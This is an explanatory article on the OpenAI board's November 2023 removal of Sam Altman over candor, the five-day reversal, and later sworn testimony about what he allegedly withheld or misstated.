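# The OpenAI board's November 2023 statement removing Sam Altman as not "consistently candid"

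## What the statement said and who had the power to issue it

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board of directors announced that Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board published the statement on OpenAI's website under the heading "OpenAI announces leadership transition" and gave no example of anything Altman had hidden or misstated. Within five days he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. People have argued ever since about what the directors meant and whether they were right. Much of the evidence emerged only in 2025 and 2026, when several of those involved testified under oath.

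In the statement, OpenAI (2023) identified the board as that of OpenAI, Inc., a 501(c)(3), which is the American tax code's label for a charity. The charity's directors had dismissed the head of a business reportedly worth $80 billion (BBC, *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*).

### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI, Inc. was incorporated as a nonprofit in Delaware in December 2015. Its certificate of incorporation, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities, gives its purpose as funding AI research for the public benefit and rules out "the private gain of any person". The research turned out to need billions of dollars' worth of computing, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, to raise the money. OpenAI (2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn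 at most 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board kept control. Everyone who invested in the subsidiary or worked for it signed an agreement that its duty to the Charter, OpenAI's published principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI put this warning in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork. In April 2023, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which set the terms for a company that investors belonged to, still opened with similar language. It stated that Aestas "may never make a profit" and had no obligation to make one.

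So the directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. They did not have to put investors' returns first, or give investors a say. Microsoft had put in billions of dollars, as the BBC noted, without getting a seat on the board. In an ordinary company, shareholders who dislike what the directors have done can vote them out. OpenAI, Inc. had no shareholders, and under its bylaws the directors were also its only members, so they elected and removed one another. (The nonprofit still controls the company today, but since a reorganisation in October 2025 it has held conventional stock alongside Microsoft and the other investors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.)

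A board like that is hard to overrule, but it can easily be kept uninformed. By November 2023, half of its members had their main jobs elsewhere, and they relied heavily on the chief executive, whom they were supposed to supervise, to tell them what the company was doing.

### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's board had nine directors at the start of 2023, a count consistent with the blogger Loeber's timeline of its membership. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Of the six who remained, Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman and OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) were employees. The other three were independent directors, who did not work for OpenAI and held no equity in it: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer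 site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

A majority is five votes on a board of nine and four on a board of six. The three independent directors therefore needed one more vote to remove Altman. Neither Altman nor Brockman was likely to vote for the removal, so the independent directors needed Sutskever's vote.

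The best evidence of how the board came to remove Altman comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, which went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026. Musk helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He was trying to prove that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission and kept important decisions from its own board, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). His lawyers therefore had reason to question the people behind the removal under oath.

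In his deposition in the case on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year". He would not call this planning, because removing Altman had not seemed feasible for most of that time. He said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Departures in 2023 created that majority, although by the time of the deposition he could not remember exactly who had left or why.

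That testimony makes it unlikely that Sutskever, at least, acted in a fit of temper. It also means that the timing depended a good deal on who happened to resign from the board, as well as on what Altman did in the autumn of 2023. But the testimony is evidence only about Sutskever, and the independent directors may have had no such plan. By his account, he first discussed his concerns with them, and they then asked him for supporting screenshots. The result was the Sutskever memo, a 52-page document of allegations.

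In the autumn of 2023, Altman and Sutskever discussed asking Toner to leave the board after she published an article critical of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he had supported the idea, at least at one point. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in a comment that the programmer Willison (2023) reposted during the crisis, argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman "a temporary majority", which he could have used to appoint friendly directors and make the majority permanent. That majority would have depended on Sutskever, because Altman and Brockman needed a third vote among the five remaining directors. Removing Toner against her will would have taken four of the six votes, so the three employees would have needed an independent director's support, as the independent directors needed an employee's to remove Altman.

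Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017, the members (that is, the directors) may remove any director at any time "with or without cause". They can make this or any other decision they could make at a meeting by signing a written consent instead, without notifying anyone, if the signers have enough votes to win at a meeting with every member present. On a board of six, that requires four signatures.

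The same bylaws require that each director receive at least 48 hours' notice of a special board meeting by telephone or electronic message, or four days' notice by first-class mail. In November 2023 the directors included Altman and Brockman. Altman's opponents had exactly the four votes they needed, so two days' warning would have given him time to win one of them back.

The 2017 text may not be word for word what applied in 2023. It limits the board to seven directors, and OpenAI later had nine, so someone must have amended it in between. But the directors' actions fit the older wording well. In *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, a report on the trial evidence, Field (2026) wrote that on 16 November all four signed a document that terminated Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. The article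 *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives the same date for the vote. According to Brockman, whose account O'Brien (2023) relayed in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, Altman heard about the decision at noon the next day, when Sutskever told him on a video call with the whole board except Brockman. Shortly afterwards, Brockman learned in a separate call that he was also off the board.

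### The argument, step by step

Most of the statement is about Murati's qualifications and OpenAI's history. The case against Altman takes up two sentences, plus a line in a quotation from the board further down. The directors wrote that they had reached their view through a "deliberative review process", a description that sits badly with the inquiry the law firm WilmerHale finished in March 2024, which found, in OpenAI's summary, that they had acted "without a full inquiry". Laid out in order, their reasoning went like this:

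1. Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board".
2. This was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities".
3. The board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI".
4. So "new leadership is necessary".

The board's claim that it had lost confidence in Altman describes the directors' state of mind, and there is little reason to doubt it. The claim that he was not consistently candid establishes very little by itself. Hardly any chief executive is candid with a board all of the time, and one forgotten email would be enough to make the claim true. The case for removing him therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that his lapses were bad enough to hinder the board's work. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what Altman had kept back and what the directors would have done if they had known it, but the board disclosed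 neither.

A board can lose confidence in a chief executive without dismissing him. If it feels badly informed, it can ask for written reports or send a lawyer to sit in on meetings. The directors' best answer is that such remedies tend to depend on the chief executive, and if he is filtering what the board hears, he can filter the reports too. That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because these directors had found another source of information in Sutskever and Murati and could have kept using it while Altman was still in his post.

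In its statement, the board gave no dates, named no product, deal or conversation, and did not claim that anyone had come to harm. It did not explain who had carried out the review, how long it had taken or whether Altman had a chance to reply. O'Brien reported the next day that OpenAI had declined to answer when reporters asked what the lack of candor was about.

One explanation for the board's silence is that there was no single offence to point to. Toner testified in 2026 that the directors' own phrase had been "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", according to Fortune (2026). A few weeks after the removal, Bloomberg (2023) reported that people familiar with the directors' thinking described months of worry about Altman's maneuvering and lack of transparency. One of them said the board feared an apology over one incident would make that incident look like the whole reason.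 This is a decent argument against publishing only one example, but it doesn't explain why the board published none, since three or four incidents would have shown the pattern.

Although the statement faulted Altman's candor, it was also rather indirect. The board wrote that Altman "will depart" and Brockman "will be stepping down as chairman", when it had just dismissed Altman and voted Brockman out of his seat. It also wrote that "the majority of the board is independent". This was correct at publication, when three of the four directors were independent, but before Altman and Brockman were removed it had been three of six.

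The board also wrote that it "anticipates a seamless transition" under Murati and that Brockman would "remain in his role at the company". Brockman quit within hours, and Murati was interim chief executive for about two days. These predictions were the only parts of the statement that employees and investors could check that weekend, though being wrong about Brockman has no bearing on whether Altman had been candid.

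### Candor, lying, malfeasance and safety

A chief executive who is candid with the board tells it what it needs to know to supervise. One who answers every question truthfully but never mentions that a major product is about to launch is not being candid, even though he has told no lies. Making false statements also shows a lack of candor. Fortune (2024) reported that when Toner spoke publicly about the removal in May 2024, she accused Altman of both withholding information and misrepresenting it. A reader of the statement in November 2023 could not have known which of the two the board meant.

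Sutskever had been blunter in private, telling the independent directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", and he confirmed at the trial that he had written those words. But much of his memo accused Altman of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Misleading an executive is a different failing from misleading the board, and the board's statement mentioned only the second.

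The statement gave so little detail that people speculated about fraud or a quarrel over AI safety. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Many followers of that movement urge caution in building advanced AI. Over the next three days, OpenAI's managers, its board and its new interim chief executive each offered an explanation.

*No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (Axios, 2023) has the full text of the memo that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent to staff on Saturday 18 November. Lightcap flatly ruled out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices", and described what had happened as "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Malfeasance is wrongdoing in office, such as fraud or the misuse of funds. Lightcap was not speaking for the directors,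 though he had talked to them several times since the announcement. He wrote that the announcement had surprised management, and he was openly unhappy with how the directors had gone about it. The phrase "breakdown in communication" also leaves open whether Altman or the board was at fault.

On Sunday night all four directors signed a memo to staff, which The New York Times saw and described in a report that the Deccan Herald ran as *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023). They blamed "Sam's behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board", which they said had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". They were restating the second step of Friday's argument more plainly, again without citing an incident to support it. The complaint, which on Friday had been about Altman's communications, now also covered his "behavior".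 This fits Toner's later testimony that the pattern included both resistance to oversight and a lack of honesty.

Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, took over from Murati that same night. In a post early on Monday, Shear (2023) wrote that he had checked the board's reasons before accepting the job. He said the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". Shear had an interest in calming people down, and in his next sentence he assured them that the board supported selling OpenAI's models, but later accounts agree with him. In a statement on leaving the board, Toner said the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and denied that it came from a wish to slow OpenAI's work (Fortune, 2023). According to OpenAI, the WilmerHale review also found that concerns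 about product safety or the pace of development were not behind the decision.

Some readers seized on the word "specific" in Shear's post, and they had a point, because his denial was narrower than Lightcap's. A board can agree with its chief executive about how dangerous a model is and still object that he misinformed it about how the company checks for danger. According to Field, the directors believed Altman had lied or left things out on subjects including OpenAI's safety processes. If they were right, the board could not supervise safety, among other things, even though it did not remove him over a disagreement about safety.

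## How the decision was reversed in five days

The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, and no court or regulator overturned their decision. But they could not make the removal last, because a board cannot force researchers to work for a new chief executive or investors to buy shares in what is left of the company.

The directors' legal position hardly weakened in those five days. Four directors remained after Altman and Brockman left the board, and even when Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four votes. They could have upheld the removal, but they would probably have been left in charge of a company with almost no employees.

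### Friday to Sunday

On Friday 17 November, the board published its statement within about an hour of Sutskever's noon call to Altman. Brockman resigned later that day, as did the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, and two other senior researchers, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest about $10 billion in cash and computing credits, had little notice of the decision, and its share price fell.

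At an all-staff meeting, Sutskever defended the removal and denied that it was a hostile takeover. He had badly misjudged how employees would react. In his 2025 deposition, he said he had not expected them to cheer, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way."

The executives wanted to know what Altman had done, and the board was reluctant to tell them. At one meeting, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, they threatened to quit unless the directors explained the decision or resigned within 30 minutes. The threat was serious because the directors needed them to keep the company running.

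The investors had no vote, but they could threaten a payout that employees expected. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a tender offer to buy existing shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If Thrive withdrew, employees would lose the cash they were counting on. The independent directors had no money at stake in the sale, so the investors' leverage worked mainly through the staff. By the weekend, Thrive and Microsoft were both reported to be seeking Altman's return, as were the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global.

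By Saturday the board was discussing whether to take Altman back. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and let him return, then missed the deadline. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as mediator. Altman wanted everyone who had voted against him to leave the board, and his return also reportedly depended on the directors absolving him of wrongdoing. Murati, Lightcap and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, were also pushing for a new board.

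### The Anthropic talks

That same weekend, according to Sutskever's testimony, the directors considered a proposal for Anthropic, a rival AI company led by former OpenAI employees, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He heard about it from Toner on a board call, then joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. As he remembered it, they were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the proposal but that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

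After the deposition came out, the Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner had publicly disputed suggesting the merger. Sutskever had not quite said that she did, since he testified that he didn't know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. According to reports from 2023, Amodei turned the board down, which suggests that someone on OpenAI's side made the approach, though not necessarily Toner. The directors had promised a "seamless transition" on Friday, but by Sunday at the latest they were running short of options.

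Sutskever also described a meeting at which the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it even more directly.

This reasoning is defensible. The directors' duty was to see that advanced AI benefits humanity, and closing the company could conceivably serve that purpose better than keeping it open. Sutskever allowed for "hypothetical extreme circumstances", but said that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. Still, it was a disastrous thing to say to executives who were threatening to quit, because it suggested that the board might not mind if they did. Toner probably did not hope for the company's ruin. Fortune reported that she professed "enormous respect for the OpenAI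 team" when she left the board.

### Murati as interim chief executive

The directors' plan depended on Murati more than on anyone else. She was the interim chief executive, and the staff knew her. Many of the complaints about Altman had come from her, as had most or all of the screenshots in the Sutskever memo.

Murati did not defend the decision. Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the removal, and "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had helped bring it about. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out. She would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, Toner said, and did not realize that her own support would legitimize it.

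Field, who reported this testimony, also described 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. They show Murati actively taking Altman's side. She had already moved to rehire him, and told him that D'Angelo knew. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to some "configuration", but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it "doesn't work" and that they needed to prepare a "plan b".

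Later Altman asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. Murati answered, "Sam this is very bad". The reply came out at the trial and inspired many memes, as Fortune noted. Murati also told him that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive. Altman asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", and offered to "just walk away if that helps". Murati replied that the board wanted a new chief executive "in place tonight", and that it would be "rando twitch guy", not her.

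This was Emmett Shear, whom the directors appointed on Sunday after two other technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, had reportedly declined. Field puts the exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning, which is hard to reconcile with a Sunday appointment, so the timestamps may come from another time zone. Murati told Altman she was "hoping Satya can help undo this", and told Nadella she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the memo in which the four directors defended their decision to the staff on Sunday night.

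In March 2024 Murati told staff that she had "fought the actions aggressively" and that former directors were making her a scapegoat to save face, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024). In testimony played at the trial, she said she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

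Murati took the same position in a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg. In the transcript, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), the interviewer asks what would have happened if she hadn't done what she did, and she answers that "quite likely OpenAI would have imploded". Some reports of the interview had her saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. The claims are similar, since what she did was mostly to work for his return, but her answer leaves open whether the company could have survived without him if she had supported the board.

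Murati's and Toner's accounts conflict less than they appear to. An executive can complain to the board about her boss without wanting him dismissed, and Murati said she stood by the feedback she had given. But she accepted the interim job when the directors offered it, which gave them some reason to expect her support. If she thought the decision was wrong, she should have told them before they published a statement that named her.

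### Microsoft's offer and the employees' letter

The board's choice of Shear caused new anger, and dozens of employees announced that they were resigning. On Monday 20 November, Microsoft hired Altman to run a new AI research group, with Brockman, Pachocki, Mądry and Sidor joining him. Nadella offered to hire every other OpenAI employee.

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave believable. Resigning alone in protest would have meant giving up a salary and a project, but an engineer who moved to Microsoft with several hundred colleagues would keep those colleagues, the same boss and probably much the same work. The offer also weakened the directors' reason for holding out. If the staff left, Altman would be building the same technology inside an ordinary corporation, with no charity overseeing him, and OpenAI, Inc. would control little more than a name and some existing models.

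Most of the staff signed a letter to the board threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned. They wrote that the way the board had removed Altman and Brockman had "undermined our mission and company", and that it had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company". Murati signed first, although according to Toner, she had been unwilling to serve unless the board legitimized its decision.

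Sources differ on how many employees signed the letter of Monday 20 November, partly because people kept signing it. The most exact figure is 745 of 770, or about 97 percent. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 that relays a Bloomberg story, gives more than 700 of about 770, which is consistent with that figure. Field gives more than 750 "within days", which may include later signatures.

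The number of signatures probably overstates how many people felt strongly. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, and it is hard to be the one person on a team who hasn't signed. The letter was also not purely spontaneous, since on Sunday night Altman had asked Murati whether it was time to send it to the board. She told him it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". She may have been paraphrasing Toner's remark about the mission. Still, a signature given out of fear or calculation was almost as much of a problem for the board as a sincere one, since the signer might well leave with the others.

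### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever was among those who signed. Early on Monday, Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked, "For real this time?" She said it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed. He also apologised publicly for his part in the board's actions.

Sutskever said in court that he backed Altman's return after Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff and most of them had threatened to leave. He felt that otherwise "the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* quotes him calling the move a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a long, desperate pass.

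Sutskever did not say that he had been wrong about Altman. At the same hearing he testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's lying, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His reversal is poor evidence that the allegations were false, because he had changed his estimate of how much harm acting on them would do.

A less flattering explanation is that Sutskever was protecting his shares, which he told the court were worth around $7 billion by May 2026, as CTech reported. In his deposition he said he had not been concerned about losing his equity on the Saturday after the removal, but his lawyer would not let him say what he thought it was worth then. His denial can't be checked. But he already held those shares when he voted to remove Altman, and between the vote and his change of mind, nearly everyone he worked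 with threatened to leave. The fear he described in court is enough to explain why he reversed his position.

### The terms of return

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman was back as chief executive on the 22nd. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor joined as chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. The three were to serve as an interim board and recruit a larger one.

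Altman made concessions to return. He and Brockman did not get their board seats back, one of the directors who had dismissed him kept his, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. Microsoft had reportedly sought a seat but did not get one in this first deal. The outgoing directors could win these concessions because nobody could lawfully replace them until they agreed to leave.

The share sale led by Thrive went ahead. Staff came to call the episode "the blip", according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*. The name understates it. Two days after Altman's return, Fortune (2023) wrote that the episode had exposed a rift between profit and purpose that "cannot be papered over with photos".

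### Would an explanation have saved the decision?

Many people blame the board's silence for the reversal, and there is good evidence for their view. The executives' ultimatum allowed the directors to explain themselves instead of resigning, so an explanation could still have helped at that point. Murati says she asked for a fuller one. Employees complained about "the process" in their letter, and more openness might have partly addressed that complaint. The silence also let Altman's supporters give their own account of why he had gone.

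Others think that the interests behind Altman would have defeated any explanation. They can point out that the two insiders who knew the allegations best both signed the letter. One of them had written 52 pages of allegations and still stopped supporting the removal within a week, so publishing three or four examples seems unlikely to have persuaded several hundred employees with shares to sell.

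That argument is weaker than it looks. Sutskever changed sides because the staff were about to leave, partly over not being told why the board had removed Altman. His reversal may have been an effect of that silence. Murati is a better test of it, since she knew much of the case from the start and says she never supported the removal. But she regarded her own complaints as "completely management related". Somebody who heard that Altman had misled the board might have judged the removal differently.

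Microsoft and Thrive would hardly have fought to bring Altman back if the directors had announced that he was stealing from the company. But Lightcap had ruled out financial malfeasance by Saturday. The directors had only a pattern of omissions and misstatements, which investors expecting an $86 billion valuation would probably have tolerated.

A fuller explanation would probably not have won over Microsoft or the investors, but it might have won over enough of the staff. That would have mattered more, because the investors had no vote and Microsoft's offer to hire the staff threatened OpenAI only if they accepted it.

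Who gave the explanation would also have mattered a great deal. Even Sutskever, a fellow director, had seen little of Toner and McCauley in 2023, and most employees probably knew them no better. But employees did know Murati. If she had told them on Friday that she had raised some of these concerns herself and would run the company while the board dealt with them, many might have waited to hear more. She now says there "wasn't any transition plan". The directors chose her on Thursday to lead the company, apparently without making sure she would defend their decision.

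## What Altman was accused of withholding or misstating, and the replies

The directors kept their examples to themselves until long after Altman had won. Toner gave her fullest account to that point in May 2024 on *The TED AI Show*, a podcast. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported her main charges. Sutskever, Murati, McCauley and Toner herself later gave sworn evidence in *Musk v. Altman*. The main allegations are these:

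| Allegation | Who made it | First-hand? | False statement or omission | Who was misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board had no advance notice of ChatGPT | Toner, 2024; Zilis, 2026 | Yes | Omission | The board |
| Altman did not disclose that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Toner, 2024 | Yes | Omission, while claiming to have no financial interest | The board |
| He gave inaccurate accounts of safety processes | Toner, 2024 | Yes | False statements | The board |
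| He misrepresented a director's view to get Toner removed | Toner, 2024 | Probably not, as she was the target | False statement | Other directors |
| He said the legal department had excused a model from safety review | Sutskever, 2023; Murati, 2026 | Murati yes, Sutskever no | False statement | Murati |

Altman replied in general terms at the trial. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). He spoke of "misunderstandings" and said he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune, Hetzner's magazine, asked about Toner's interview.

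### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time, testified at the trial that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", Khaleej Times reported. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, but Toner had said much the same two years earlier.

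Altman has a fair defense here. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, built on a type of model that developers could already pay to use, and management could reasonably have seen it as a new interface rather than a new product. The directors also did not treat the omission as grounds for dismissal at the time, and removed him almost a year later. The omission counts against him mainly as an early example of the board finding out late.

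Altman's alleged silence about the Startup Fund is harder to excuse. The fund invests venture capital in young AI companies under OpenAI's name. In Transformer's summary of the podcast, Toner said Altman never told the board that he owned it, although he kept describing himself as an independent director with "no financial interest in the company".

A director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that the fund was allegedly not paying out to its intended investors, according to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*. The board took months more to establish that Altman owned the fund. *Trial by Fire* relays the account of Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed dozens of insiders for a book about Altman.

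A manager can own a fund for legal convenience while its profits go to others, and OpenAI has given roughly this explanation for Altman's ownership of the fund that bears its name. That addresses the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but not the complaint about candor. A director who says he has no financial interests should tell his colleagues that he owns such a fund, even if they would then agree that it doesn't matter.

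Altman had also described himself as having "no financial interest" in OpenAI. He confirmed in court that he holds an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake. If he already held the indirect interest in 2023, his description was not strictly true.

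### What the board heard about safety

Toner also said that Altman had more than once given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that the directors therefore could not tell how well those processes were working.

Hagey reported two incidents, which TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarizes: Altman misrepresented which enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, had safety approval, and he failed to tell the board that Microsoft had tested the unreleased model in India.

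Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the trial that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's deployment safety board (DSB) had evaluated it. The DSB reviews models internally before release. Campbell accepted that this model posed no major risk, but she worried about the precedent. CryptoRank, a news site, quoted her as wanting safety processes "we know are being followed reliably". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* described the deployment as one of the red flags that led the board to remove Altman.

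The allegation about the approvals is more serious than the one about the test in India. Microsoft carried out the test, so Altman's fault was at most that he didn't tell the board about it, and even that depends on what he knew when he next met the directors. But if he told the board that the DSB had cleared features it had not cleared, he made a false statement about something the directors were there to supervise. That allegation fits the wording of the board's statement better than any other made public. The evidence for it is thinner than the evidence about ChatGPT, however, since it rests largely on Toner's recollection and Hagey's interviews.

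### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023, Toner and her co-authors published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. According to Hetzner, Altman was furious. Toner said he then "started lying to other board members" to try to force her out. He allegedly misreported one director's view of her to another, making it sound as if her removal already had support. Transformer noted that her accusation matched earlier reporting in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal.

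Altman had some reason to want Toner gone. Even Sutskever, who later voted with her to dismiss Altman, testified that he found her article "strange" and remembered it as praising Anthropic. Asked whether it was appropriate for an OpenAI director to publish it, he said he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate". Sutskever had at one point supported removing her or asking her to leave.

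The complaint is therefore about how Altman tried to remove a director, not the attempt itself. Chief executives lobby their boards about membership all the time, and a director who publicly favors a competitor should expect some of it. But on a board of six, where four votes decide, an undecided director may well go along with a removal that already seems to have enough votes, so a false report of one director's opinion can produce a majority that didn't exist before.

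Lying would also have been risky, because the two directors could have caught it by comparing notes. Altman may instead have been careless about the truth, or may have misread a lukewarm remark as agreement. Toner is not the best witness on this, since she was the subject of these conversations and presumably learned of them from colleagues. She also had a personal stake, because Altman was trying to remove her while she was deciding whether to remove him.

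Toner said the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing Altman when the episode happened, and that it gave them another reason not to trust him.

### Murati and the deployment safety board

The allegation with the most direct sworn evidence concerns what Altman told Murati and, on its face, does not involve the board. In a video deposition played at the trial, Murati said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

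*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4. Murati asked Jason Kwon, who was OpenAI's general counsel at the time according to the news site TokenFeed, and found that his account differed from Altman's. According to TokenFeed, she made sure the model went through the DSB anyway.

This was a lie only if Altman said the lawyers had cleared the model when he knew they had not. Murati heard the statement herself and learned the lawyers' view from Kwon, who was in a position to know, but she inferred what Altman knew. Lawyers often hedge, and a chief executive in a hurry to launch a product can take "probably not required" to mean "not required".

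Murati knew both Altman and Kwon well, which gives her opinion some weight, but Kwon's own account would carry more. Kwon was among the executives who pressed for a new board on the weekend after the removal, which may suggest that he didn't think Altman had misrepresented his legal advice. But Murati also pressed for a new board, which weakens that inference.

Sutskever had included the same incident in his memo to the independent directors, in a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about it in 2025, he said that all the screenshots in the section came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon. He said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He also now realized that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the review, although "back then, I thought I knew it".

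This admission was damaging, but when the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati's testimony largely makes up for his lack of firsthand knowledge, because Altman was talking to her.

Taken literally, the incident doesn't support a charge about Altman's "communications with the board", since he was speaking to an executive. There are two ways to connect it to the charge. The first is that directors learn about safety mostly from executives, so a falsehood told to the chief technology officer could reach the board as her honest mistake. That danger was real, but in this case Murati checked what Altman had told her.

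The other connection is an inference about Altman's character. If he would misstate legal advice to get a model past a safety check, he might also misstate approvals to directors. The inference has some force because Toner separately accused him of almost exactly that. On its own, though, the GPT-4 Turbo incident is a reason to object to how Altman ran the company, and the board gave a different reason for dismissing him.

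### The Sutskever memo

The DSB section was part of the 52-page memo, which opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever believed the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo to the three independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make" the discussions about him "disappear".

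Reports in 2026 described roughly 70 pages rather than 52. The larger figure comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays it as the length of the memos about both Altman and Brockman. Sutskever testified that he also wrote a separate memo criticizing Brockman and sent it to the board, which probably accounts for the difference.

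Murati supplied many of the grievances and most or all of the screenshots. According to TBPN Digest's summary of Hagey, she had told the board that Altman's management had caused years of dysfunction and that Brockman went around her to deal with Altman directly. At the trial, she said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". One section of the memo is titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback".

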